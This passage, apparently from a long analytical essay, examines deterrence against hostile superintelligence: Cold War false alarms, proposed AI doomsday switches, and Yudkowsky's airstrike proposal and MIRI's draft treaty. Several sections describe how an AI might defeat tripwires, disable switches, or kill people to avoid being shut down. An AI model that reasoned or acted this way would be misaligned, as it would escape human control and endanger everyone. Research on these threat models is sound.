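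On 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory, and later the Pentagon's screens also showed an attack. Hart and Goldwater report that the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things.

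A faulty chip caused the alarm. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip had been randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. Engineers confirmed this by running the equipment in the same configuration until the error returned three days later, when bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the message. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war, but the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". In 1985 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported that false events were still occurring.

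On 26 September 1983, a computer in the Soviet satellite warning system reported one missile launched from the United States and then several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, found no fault in the equipment, but the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm the launches. He also thought that the Americans were unlikely to attack without warning and would not start a war with only a few missiles, and he considered the satellite system too new to trust. He reported a false alarm. Investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

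Podvig thinks the many accounts that say Petrov saved the world are exaggerated. The alarm had probably gone up the chain of command automatically, and he finds no evidence that Petrov's superiors were ready to believe it. Even if they had been, they could only have sent the preliminary command at that stage. Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false, but under the procedure other people would have had several more chances to do so.

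On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large rocket rising from northern Norway. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch, but the warning had probably not reached the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to his commanders. Podvig doubts that he did, partly because some evidence suggests that officials first demonstrated the briefcase to him after the incident. No account suggests that anyone sent the preliminary command.

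### Doubt and time

People caught all of these errors, including the ones that people had caused. In January 1978, while showing his station to a visiting Party official, the commander of a Soviet radar unit ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The computer reported a missile attack from China. An army command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the reported missiles were due to land. An automatic device that had to respond at once would have left no time to call off the alarm.

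A computer could have caught some of the errors. After June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command had instructions to compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors, and a program could have made the same comparison. Petrov's judgment would have been harder to automate. The false signal came from the sensors themselves, and he judged it partly by asking why anyone would attack with so few missiles. Programmers could have written a rule to ignore very small attacks, but they would have had to foresee the problem, and an enemy who learned of the rule could have exploited it.

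Podvig gives most of the credit to Soviet procedure, which required the leaders to wait for actual nuclear explosions. They might even have assumed that a single explosion was an accident and chosen not to respond. A tripwire meant to fire before a new AI has harmed anyone could not depend on that kind of proof.

However, the same doubt weakens deterrence. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, because the others recognized the order as a mistake. Such doubt reduces the risk of an accident, but an officer who ignores a false order might also ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether American controllers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first.

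The record is also incomplete. Podvig writes that there are almost no documents about Soviet accidents and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents have become public. A disaster would also probably have left nobody to study it, so the absence of one is weaker evidence that the systems were safe than it seems.

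### The 2019 proposal for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated system for the United States in an article called "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". According to Field, they argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI were leaving a president too little time to respond to an attack. They suggested that the country might need an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the nuclear forces. They also discussed alternatives, including forces better able to survive a first strike and a greater willingness to attack first, but Field thought they clearly preferred the AI.

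The proposed American system would have removed Perimeter's main safeguard, which is that it waits for nuclear explosions before acting. The American system would have acted on its own assessment of an incoming threat, possibly before any weapon had landed.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Field interviewed, raised the problem of automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated systems. In one experiment, pilots said they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In the simulator they believed it anyway, and afterwards they said they had seen confirming evidence that did not exist. Horowitz worried that a future Petrov might not use his judgment, or "that there is no Petrov". He also pointed out that developers train AI on large sets of real examples, but no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so the developers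 would have to rely entirely on simulations. His worry about simulated data applies at least as strongly to a detector for superintelligence, since nobody has ever observed a superintelligence.

Horowitz also rejected the premise that speed was essential, because a country whose weapons can survive an attack does not have to respond quickly. Lowther and McGiffin replied that a second strike comes only after a first. They were right, but a faster response would not necessarily prevent the first strike either, since the enemy's missiles would already be in the air.

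An older answer to the threat of decapitation relies on human commanders instead of a machine. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation themselves if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States could spread launch authority more widely again if it feared that an AI-equipped enemy might assassinate the president. Spreading authority is dangerous because it lets more people start a war, but each of them can still doubt the instrument readings.

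### Pledges to keep humans in control

Governments have since moved away from the 2019 proposal, at least in public. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar pledges that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, which has Perimeter, was not part of the 2022 pledges or the 2024 agreement.

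These are political declarations that no inspectors verify, and a later government could abandon them without breaking a treaty. The US-China statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it does not forbid AI in the warning systems that inform that decision, where the automation bias Horowitz describes would cause harm. A nuclear-armed tripwire that fired without a human order would still clearly violate the statement.

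## Online proposals for a doomsday switch aimed at AI

A few internet users have proposed a switch for AI that would act by itself once large numbers of people were dead, whereas governments have pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. They posted their ideas on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where people discuss AI risk. The posts are informal, have small audiences, and contain no worked-out designs. One author admitted that the idea might be naive, and another ended by inviting harsh criticism. Still, the posts seem to state the idea as directly as anyone has, and the replies, some only a sentence long, raise most of the serious objections.

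### The proposed switches

One Effective Altruism Forum user asked whether a few astronauts on an asteroid could deter a hostile AI. The crew would have no regular contact with Earth. If they saw Earth's lights go out, they would send a weapon to destroy the planet so that the AI could not finish its plans. The user thought that if mutual assured destruction had restrained humans, it should surely work on "more rational agents". Isolation would make it harder for the AI to deceive the crew, but it would also stop anyone from telling them that the lights had gone out for a harmless reason. Two people replied, and after a short exchange the user agreed that the problem was more complicated.

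The "Stochastic Dead Man's Switch", proposed in a LessWrong post, would be implanted in a random selection of people before a superintelligence exists. If a carrier died in a way that is improbable in ordinary life but likely during an AI takeover, the switch would set off nuclear bombs, electromagnetic-pulse devices or anything else that would cause enough havoc. The same author suggested a second threat. If an AI went rogue, people would broadcast a message into deep space asking whoever received it to destroy any intelligence expanding from Earth. Nobody can call back a radio signal, so even a tiny chance that someone would hear it and comply might give the AI a reason to keep people content enough not to send it.

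*Exploring Last Resort Measures for AI Alignment* describes "Humanity's Extinction Switch", which would respond only to human extinction. Its author had attended a conference on AI and cryptocurrency in May 2023 at Zuzalu, a temporary community in Montenegro. Many people around the world would keep sending signals to a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. If the signals stopped, the switch would unplug every AI server and any server that could train a replacement. The author asked why anyone should bother to unplug an AI after everyone was dead, and the apparent answer is that an AI that knew about the switch would not want to set it off.

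This proposal would do the least damage if it went wrong, because it disables computers without harming the planet. Its author still worried about human error and malice, and about countries using false triggers as a weapon in the race between East and West.

LessWrong's moderators rejected the post under a standard heading for low-quality or introductory material on AI. The moderator who explained the decision called the author's thinking "pretty fine" but said that nobody knows how to program an AI to care about something like humanity being dead. The moderator suggested that the author think about how to make an AI reliably recognize that a dead man's switch had fired.

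In *More Thoughts on the Human-AGI War*, posted on 27 December 2023, Ahrenbach argued that people can make a limited number of moves before AGI arrives, and that anything they try afterwards will probably fail. He therefore wanted them to prepare everything beforehand and assume that the AI would know about it. He proposed treaties, limits built into chips, and dead man's switches that would destroy whatever the AI valued most. He also wanted people to give up their ability to make further moves once AGI existed, since the AI could otherwise trick or coerce them into making bad ones. None of the other posts goes this far, and giving up that ability would leave nobody able to repair a faulty switch. The post scored −3 on LessWrong and drew no comments on the Effective Altruism Forum.

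### Why the authors threaten the AI and not its developers

All of these switches threaten the AI, and none is triggered by a company starting to build a forbidden system, probably because of what their proposers expected to happen. Ahrenbach thought that somebody would probably create an unaligned AGI within a decade and that people were too divided to respond well, so he wanted something that would still help after developers had gone ahead. Deaths are also easier to define than dangerous capabilities, although a trigger based on deaths can only respond after people have started dying.

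The closest proposal aimed at developers is much milder. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* suggests fitting AI companies' data centres with remote kill switches and giving access to developers, executives, board members and several political leaders. Any one of them could threaten to shut down a company's research and services until it met safety criteria. The US government might also hold a switch for China's leading laboratories, and the Chinese government one for America's, with an international agency monitoring both. The paper cites mutual assured destruction as a precedent.

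The kill switch avoids the worst features of a doomsday device. Officials could use it without killing everyone, which makes the threat easier to believe. They could also test it regularly, as the author recommended, whereas nobody could fully test a doomsday device without destroying the world. The author wanted many people to have access so that somebody with a credible concern could act on it, but giving many people access to a doomsday device would let any of them end the world. The obvious weakness of the kill switch is that a government could use it to cripple a foreign competitor for reasons unrelated to safety. People who want to deter states from building AI have mostly turned to threats of sabotage or war.

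### What the AI would have to lose

The asteroid crew and implanted switch proposals both assume that any ambitious AI will need the Earth, or at least its own survival. That is a reasonable guess for an AI with long-range plans, but an AI that could finish its task quickly would lose less if it or the Earth were destroyed.

Ahrenbach planned to build in a preference for self-preservation rather than rely on a guess. He thought any other preference would do if it was easy to encode and easy to threaten. He imagined an AI that wanted, above everything else, to protect a painting of a trash can on the Moon. The painting would sit in a container that would ignite on a signal from Earth. Ahrenbach preferred this to destroying the planet, and it is clearly better, because a false trigger would burn a painting and kill nobody. But a false trigger would also leave the AI with no further reason to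 behave. Reliably instilling such a preference is also close to the problem the LessWrong moderator described as unsolved.

The person who proposed the implanted switches assumed that the AI would lose very little by sparing people. But people who were spared might try to switch the AI off. The forum user who described the asteroid noticed this problem when imagining an AI whose only task was to calculate a very distant digit of pi. If the AI was certain that people would interrupt the calculation, it might defeat fifty deterrents and kill everyone rather than let them.

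This changes the comparison *p* × *D* > *C*, in which *C* is what the AI loses by sparing humanity. *C* now includes whatever the AI expects to lose if people shut it down. An AI that cares only about its task could expect to lose everything it values in a shutdown, and no device can threaten it with a greater loss.

People in another LessWrong discussion ran into the same difficulty through game theory. One participant argued that people have a reason to destroy an AI because they can never be sure it is harmless, and that an AI that foresees this has a reason to destroy them first. A second participant pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the same reasoning to recommend a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The attack never happened, and this participant thought von Neumann had overlooked that a second strike makes attacking first a losing move. The first participant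 hoped people could build a similar assurance against an AI, but expected it to be much harder.

The two cases also differ because each superpower under mutual assured destruction could expect to survive as long as neither attacked, while an AI that people intend to switch off has no such expectation. A promise to leave it running might therefore deter it as much as the device would. None of the proposals mentions such a promise, and people who believed the AI was dangerous would be reluctant to keep one.

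### Whether the AI would believe the threat

An AI that learns from the internet will probably read about the device, but convincing it that the device will work is much harder than informing it. One person who answered the asteroid question wrote that anything powerful enough to threaten everyone on Earth would probably be powerful enough to defeat the deterrent too. A capable AI might well defeat the switch in a way the designers had not foreseen.

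A LessWrong user proposed that people shut down data centres if an AI escaped, shut down the power grid if it spread, and keep a dead man's switch in reserve in case it decided to kill everyone. Someone replied that real governments would not shut down the grid while the AI was causing no trouble, so the AI would cause none until it was ready to survive the consequences. In that case, the threat would only delay a takeover. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to make the AI safe, but they would have little reason to hurry if the AI appeared to be behaving well.

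The same person asked the user to imagine being held prisoner by aliens about as intelligent as golden retrievers. The aliens watch the cage with cameras and will blow up all life on the planet if they see the prisoner outside. But they also visit every day for help with research, essays and court cases, and they have given the prisoner a laptop with an internet connection. The story is a fair reminder that people would be relying on the AI they were trying to threaten. The user replied that the switch was meant to deter the AI from killing everyone, not from escaping. That aim is more modest, but an AI that had already escaped would have more freedom to try to disable the switch.

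Even an AI with no wish to harm anyone would have reason to disable a machine that might destroy the Earth by mistake. This weakens another of Ahrenbach's suggestions, to announce the defences in advance and treat any attempt to remove them as strong evidence that the AI was trying to break free. That inference would be fairly sound if the switch threatened only a painting, but if it threatened the whole planet, a well-meaning AI might behave much as a hostile one would.

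### Harm that does not set off the switch

A switch responds to some measurable sign of disaster, and the AI may be able to cause the disaster without producing the sign. The other answer to the asteroid question said the AI could keep the lights on and surround them with paperclips, a reference to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Ahrenbach saw the same flaw in his own plan. He expected the AI to keep the people who held the switches alive in comas and kill everybody else.

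The implanted switches partly address this, because an AI that does not know who carries them has to spare everyone to be sure of sparing the carriers. But the switches detect only certain kinds of death. The author wanted people to be "alive and happy", but the switches don't measure happiness, so an AI could satisfy them by keeping all of humanity in captivity. The extinction switch is even easier to satisfy, because a small group of survivors could keep the signal going after almost everyone else had died.

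Designers could make the trigger fire after fewer deaths or lesser harms, but it would then also fire more often by mistake. For example, a nuclear war between two countries could kill many people with implants in ways that would be highly improbable in normal life. These deaths could trigger the switches even though no AI had taken over, and the switches would then set off more bombs.

### The case for many devices

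When the user who proposed the asteroid deterrent heard that an AI could probably defeat it, the user proposed having ten. The user suggested that with enough deterrents, defeating them all would be so difficult that the AI would find it simpler to do its task without killing anybody.

The arithmetic partly supports this. If the AI has a chance *d* of defeating any one device, and the devices are independent, its chance of defeating all *n* of them is *d*ⁿ. If *d* is 90 percent, that chance is about 35 percent for ten devices and about 0.5 percent for fifty.

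A commenter replied that this substitutes one risk for another, because the devices might go off by accident and destroy the Earth. The new risk grows by the same arithmetic. If each device has a chance *a* of firing by accident in a given year, and one firing is enough to destroy the Earth, the yearly chance of destruction is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ, or roughly *n* times *a* when *a* is small. If *a* is one in a thousand, ten devices would give about a 1 percent chance each year, and fifty would give nearly 5 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but the risk rises with the number of devices whenever each can fire by mistake.

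The benefit is also less certain than the formula suggests, because all the devices face the same AI. If the AI is clever enough to defeat one, it can probably defeat others, so the chance that it defeats all fifty could be far higher than 0.5 percent. Using very different designs would help, but it would also give each device its own ways of failing.

Designers could instead require several devices to agree before any of them fired, which would make accidents much rarer. But the AI could then prevent a firing by disabling just enough devices to block agreement, rather than all of them. With ten devices and a rule that six must agree, it would need to disable only five.

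The danger of accidents matters most to people who still see some chance of a good outcome. Somebody on LessWrong suggested returning to desperate plans that others had discarded as too risky. Someone replied that such plans are more appealing when their failure does not also destroy the futures in which there was still hope. Ahrenbach evidently had some hope too, since he wrote of surviving and solving alignment later.

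### Keeping AI dependent on human labour

An AI that needs people to keep it running has a reason to spare them even if nobody builds a doomsday device. A post from AI Impacts, a research group, argues that because AI runs on electricity and people run the power plants, "murdering all humans is suicide" for an AI in anything like today's economy. *AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post, adds that an AI that cared about its own survival would first need robots to replace miners, truckers, mechanics and the staff of data centres and chip factories. It argues that replacing them all in order to kill people would be very expensive and risky.

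As a deterrent, AI's dependence on human maintenance has advantages over a switch. There is no trigger that could misfire, and nobody has to decide whether to retaliate, because the machines stop when the people who maintain them are gone. An Effective Altruism Forum user who favoured the idea also wanted to control where companies make and use AI chips.

The protection lasts only as long as AI depends on human labour, and forecasts of how long that will be vary widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI systems and their robots could sustain themselves and expand without any human labour. Cotra, who works for the AI evaluator METR, thought this was more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, put the chance at under 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20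 percent chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main reasons were that robots still handle objects far less well than people do and break down too often, and that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is unwritten. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answered that robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies, and that companies will train AI in these unwritten skills because doing so is profitable. She also thought that a superintelligence might find a route that did not depend on humanoid robots. A commenter on the AI Impacts post similarly complained that it overstated the AI's difficulties by overlooking obvious ways to reduce them.

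Yamakawa (2024) concluded in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* that AI could take more than a century to become completely self-sufficient at current levels of technology. He based this estimate on language models' ratings of the difficulty of 21 technologies, so it deserves little weight compared with a forecast from someone who has studied robots.

The number of people the AI needs matters at least as much as how long it needs them. Cotra described an earlier stage in which an AI directs about a thousand unskilled workers through head-mounted cameras and earpieces. Lee thought running such a society would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, but he expected it to become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. Even tens of millions would be less than 2 percent of the people now alive. Dependence on these workers would give the AI a reason to keep them, but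 it would not protect anyone else. Lee hoped people would refuse to work under such conditions, but refusing would be difficult if the AI controlled their food supply.

Every company that automates a mine or a chip factory also weakens this deterrent slightly, and Cotra expects demand for AI chips to push manufacturers toward automation. Yamakawa noted that people might deliberately delay self-sufficient AI to keep their bargaining power. He warned that if the AI was designed to maintain its own existence, such a delay could entrench its conflict with people.

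### Turchin's message to future AI

Alexey Turchin instead tried to persuade AI to spare humanity, in an open letter titled *Message to Any Future AI* (2017), which he entered for an AI alignment prize. He wrote it mainly for what he called a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. The 2021 version contains about forty arguments that sparing humanity would serve the AI's own goals, whatever they were.

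Most of the arguments weigh a very small sacrifice against a possible benefit. An AI that controlled a galaxy could devote a millionth of its resources to people, which would give them the energy of 100,000 stars. Doing so would protect the AI against possibilities it could not rule out, such as that it was living in a simulation built to test how it treats people, or that it would someday meet other powerful beings who cared how it had behaved.

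The simulation argument comes closest to a doomsday switch. Turchin credits an earlier version to Rolf Nelson, who publicly promised in 2007 that if people built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate the hostile AIs that might have arisen instead and turn off any that destroyed its simulated humanity. A real hostile AI could not tell whether it was one of the simulations, so it would have a reason to spare humanity. Turchin thought the AI might doubt that Nelson would ever be able to keep this promise, so he revised the argument so that it did not depend on anyone building a friendly AI. The threat relies only on the AI's uncertainty, so the AI has no hardware to attack, and a false alarm cannot destroy the Earth.

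This approach may fail to persuade the AI. Turchin compared his arguments to Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite, and he considered two standard objections. An AI might ignore all very unlikely rewards to protect itself from manipulation. It might also find equally unlikely reasons to kill everyone, such as the chance that people will rebel, and these could cancel out the reasons to spare them. He answered the first objection by arguing that a simulation is not unlikely, with a probability above 50 percent if one accepts Bostrom's reasoning. He answered the second by noting that killing everyone is irreversible, while an AI that spares people can always change its mind. This is a good argument for waiting, but it doesn't protect people if the AI later finds a reason to kill them. Turchin estimated that publishing the text improved humanity's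 chances of survival by roughly 1 percent, but nobody can check this estimate.

*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, 2023) offered future AIs further reasons to preserve humanity, and *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) updated the letter. A commenter on Miller's appeal worried that such arguments might reduce the risk of extinction only by increasing the risk of suffering, since they give an AI no clear reason to make people's lives worth living.

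*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs legal rights so that they could trade with people, on the theory that both sides would gain far more from trade than from war. One reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Another writer, replying to Miller's letter under the same title, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, doubted that people would have anything to sell, because an AI could provide everything for itself faster and with less waste. This writer also questioned how many people an AI would keep even if it wanted to preserve the species, pointing out that people need only a few thousand three-toed sloths to conserve them.

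## The 2023 TIME article and threats of war to stop superintelligence

The best-known proposal to stop superintelligence by force relies on threats against governments and involves no doomsday device. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, made it in a TIME article published on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

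### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky expected that if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He thought learning to build one safely could easily take thirty years or more. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations that create new AI models. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for training, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. Governments and armies would have to obey the same rules as companies.

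Two sentences about enforcement drew most of the attention. In one, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the other, he wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. The allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that would reduce the risk of large training runs.

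If the threat fails and somebody has to carry it out, a doomsday device kills everyone, while an airstrike destroys one data centre and nearly everyone else survives unless the country under attack retaliates with nuclear weapons. The attackers accept the risk of nuclear war in order to stop superintelligence and would be very glad to avoid it, whereas the builders of a doomsday device need the prospect of mass death as their threat.

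The threat of an airstrike is also more credible than the threat of a doomsday device. An airstrike is mostly denial, in MIRI's sense, because it destroys the builder's machines. That is what the attackers want, so they don't need an automatic trigger to make them carry it out. Officials would decide on each strike, so they could first ask for an inspection, which might show that the cluster was being used for something harmless, such as weather forecasting. That answers much of Kahn's complaint that his doomsday machine left nobody a chance to intervene. But the attackers couldn't control how the other government responded.

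### The headlines and Yudkowsky's reply

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching" the technology. The TIME article contains no such threat. The headline has more basis, because Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a nuclear exchange. Most people would probably agree that a nuclear war with survivors is better than human extinction, so the main disagreement is whether advanced AI would kill everyone. Business Insider instead led with his demand to "shut it all down."

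On social media, people accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and some brought up terrorism and doomsday cults. His defenders answered that a policy of bombing illegal data centres is meant to stop anyone from building them, much as police who are willing to shoot bank robbers hope that nobody will rob a bank.

Yudkowsky replied in two notes, dated 30 and 31 March, which later copies of the article include. In the first he argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had said honestly what his treaty would require so that others could argue it was too much. He also wrote that threatening force and never having to use it was "not very morally distinct" from using it. This concession allows people who think the strikes would be wrong to object to the threat as well.

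In the second note, Yudkowsky said he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first, and that the taboo against doing so still made sense to him. He meant that the allies should destroy a data centre that might kill everyone, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He would accept the risk that the other country would start a nuclear exchange.

He wanted governments to be this blunt so that other countries would not misjudge them. Suppose that Britain, the United States and China all believe that large GPU clusters could wipe out humanity, and that Russia builds one and promises nuclear retaliation if anybody attacks it. If Russia wrongly expects the allies to back down, a nuclear war could begin. Yudkowsky thought the allies should therefore announce their intentions well in advance, and that this would hold even if they were wrong about the danger of AI. Dr. Strangelove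 makes the same point about its doomsday machine, which cannot deter anyone while it is secret.

A clear warning prevents only wars that come from misunderstanding. Two governments can understand each other perfectly and still refuse to back down, and a public promise makes backing down more humiliating for both.

### Whether an airstrike would start a war

VICE's more serious objection was about escalation. It noted that the Pentagon had recently shot down a Chinese balloon over the United States, and asked how Washington would respond to an airstrike on a data centre in San Antonio. It expected a strike by either country on the other to start a war, and a full nuclear exchange to kill billions of people. It also argued that people have seen what nuclear weapons do, whereas the AI Yudkowsky feared was hypothetical. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which weakens this last comparison,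 but the danger of escalation remains.

VICE imagined the United States and China bombing each other, but in Yudkowsky's example both belong to the coalition, which would remove the scenario that worried VICE most. The coalition would still face Russia if Russia stayed out, and VICE considered it "asinine" to think that one nuclear superpower could talk another into giving up AI.

Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum added Israel's 2007 attack on a suspected Syrian reactor, and noted that neither had led to war. Another reader answered that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia over its conduct. Iran also had no nuclear weapons when the United States struck it in June 2025, an attack that the website of the book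 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites as a precedent. These cases make it plausible that a powerful country could destroy a weaker country's data centre without causing a large war, but they give little reason to expect the same of an attack on a nuclear power.

Forum readers also argued about whether the proposal was ordinary treaty enforcement. One compared it to the ban on biological weapons, and thought that ban's supporters would have expected a state that flagrantly ignored it to face retaliation, possibly including military force. Others objected that Yudkowsky's proposal would allow attacks on countries that had never signed. Yudkowsky accepted that most treaties bind only their members and that striking an outsider would be "extraordinary". But he thought it was impossible to make a ban depend on every country's consent, because a single refusal would defeat it.

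The acceptable risk of war depends mainly on how dangerous the data centre is. In an early LessWrong discussion of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one critic put the risk of ruin from AI at about 1 percent and said Yudkowsky's proposals were "deranged" at that level. The critic said that if the risk were 50 percent or more, everyone would want to ban thinking machines.

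A rough calculation supports the critic. Suppose an airstrike lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by *r*, and has a chance *q* of starting a nuclear war that kills a fraction *f* of humanity. It saves lives on average if

*r* > *q* × *f*

If the war would kill half of humanity and the strike removes a 1 percent chance of extinction, the chance of war has to be below 2 percent for the strike to save lives on average. If the strike removes a 50 percent chance of extinction, it does no worse on average than not striking, even if war is certain. This counts only people now alive, and somebody who also cares about future generations would accept a greater risk of war to prevent extinction. However, the strike can remove far less risk than the data centre poses. If another country will build the same system a year later, destroying the first data centre delays the danger by only a year. An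 airstrike is therefore much more useful as part of a ban that covers everyone.

One reply to the critic was that even a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, which would justify decades of safety research. That argument does justify the research, but research does not risk a nuclear war. The critic also thought a ban could delay medical advances and cause hundreds of millions of deaths or more. The critic wanted large funding for life-extension research in return for accepting a ban.

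### Sympathizers and the April Fools' parody

People who shared Yudkowsky's fears disagreed about whether the article had helped. One forum reader expected it to fail as policy and to make AI safety researchers lose credibility with people who took the risk seriously but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. A sympathetic blogger would have left out the two sentences about enforcement, because hostile readers could so easily use them against the article.

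Other sympathizers thought the bluntness was useful. In the LessWrong discussion, a supporter said that many people suspected the six-month letter was a ploy by companies losing the AI race, but that nobody could suspect this of Yudkowsky's article. A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing. A forum reader sent it to four friends outside the field. One friend thought it sensible to slow AI down drastically, and another favoured safeguards but found the article overwrought. These reactions don't measure the article's effect on the public, but Yudkowsky was still correcting versions of its sentences about enforcement in 2026.

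Matthew Barnett's April Fools' post on LessWrong, *Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology* (2023), parodies the article almost sentence by sentence. In the parody, the worldwide moratorium is an improvement but doesn't go far enough. People must destroy all technology, including sharpened stones, and forget how to make fire, since any exception raises the chance that civilization will return and start training AI again. A limit on calories will fall over the generations to offset any rise in human intelligence through natural selection. If a tribe catches too many gazelles, other tribes must be willing to choke its members one by one with their bare hands.

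Readers carried on the joke. One wanted to outlaw thinking about technology. Another said that only a "lifeless husk of a planet" would be safe, an idea close to a doomsday device, and a third proposed obliterating the universe. The parody makes a fair point, because if preventing extinction outweighs every cost, there is no obvious place to stop. One commenter made the same complaint seriously, objecting to reasoning in which a horrifying scenario always wins "no matter how low or uncertain the probability". Yudkowsky's proposal does have a stopping point, since it aims to keep people alive and a war that killed everyone would defeat that aim.

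### A moratorium backed by nuclear threats

A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum did propose the nuclear threats that VICE had attributed to Yudkowsky. Its author set aside the danger that superintelligence would escape control, and assumed that an American one would be obedient and in good hands. The essay imagines the AI race in reverse, with China ahead by an unknown margin and refusing to negotiate. Americans believe they would be hopelessly outmatched in a war against a Chinese superintelligence, and that narrowing the gap would not help, because even a lead of a few months might be decisive. Congress gradually concludes that it must demand a halt and, if China does not comply quickly, launch a nuclear first strike. The author argued that Beijing would reason the same way about an American superintelligence, which might leave China unable to retaliate with its nuclear weapons.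 Winning the race could therefore lead to the destruction of the United States.

The author proposed a global moratorium, with the United States going first by making credible commitments. The threat of nuclear attack would probably still be necessary to make countries comply. But starting early would allow several years to set up a monitoring agency and bring in more countries. The author also wanted time to recheck an apparent violation and negotiate before anyone launched a weapon, because the Cold War had shown that even very carefully designed nuclear systems can go wrong.

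The argument depends on whether a superintelligence could neutralize a nuclear arsenal, which nobody knows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares speculating about this to gorillas "pondering how they might be defeated by human beings". But leaders might act on the fear alone. The same paper argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. The essay's concern about how a country losing the race would behave is therefore justified, even if its story of a nuclear ultimatum is only one possibility.

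The essay's remedy is less convincing. The delay would protect against false alarms only while every country was years from superintelligence. If a secret project seemed a few weeks from success, officials would again have to choose between acting on doubtful evidence and acting too late. Making the threat nuclear also makes a mistake far more deadly, even though a conventional missile can destroy a data centre.

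It is also unclear that China would "certainly" join, as the author claimed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and a moratorium, and concludes that stopping can serve a state's own interest when the expected cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy. The paper finds limited room for a moratorium at present, but reports signs that governments are starting to take the cost more seriously. If the paper is right, threats matter mainly for governments that don't fear superintelligence, because those that do have their own reason to accept a moratorium.

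### Protective Actions in the draft treaty

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which turns Yudkowsky's general idea into rules. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

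Most of the treaty is about detecting violations and settling disputes before anyone considers force. A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could order an inspection, and inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours. An innocent country would have days to clear itself, while American and Soviet officers often had only minutes to recognize a false alarm.

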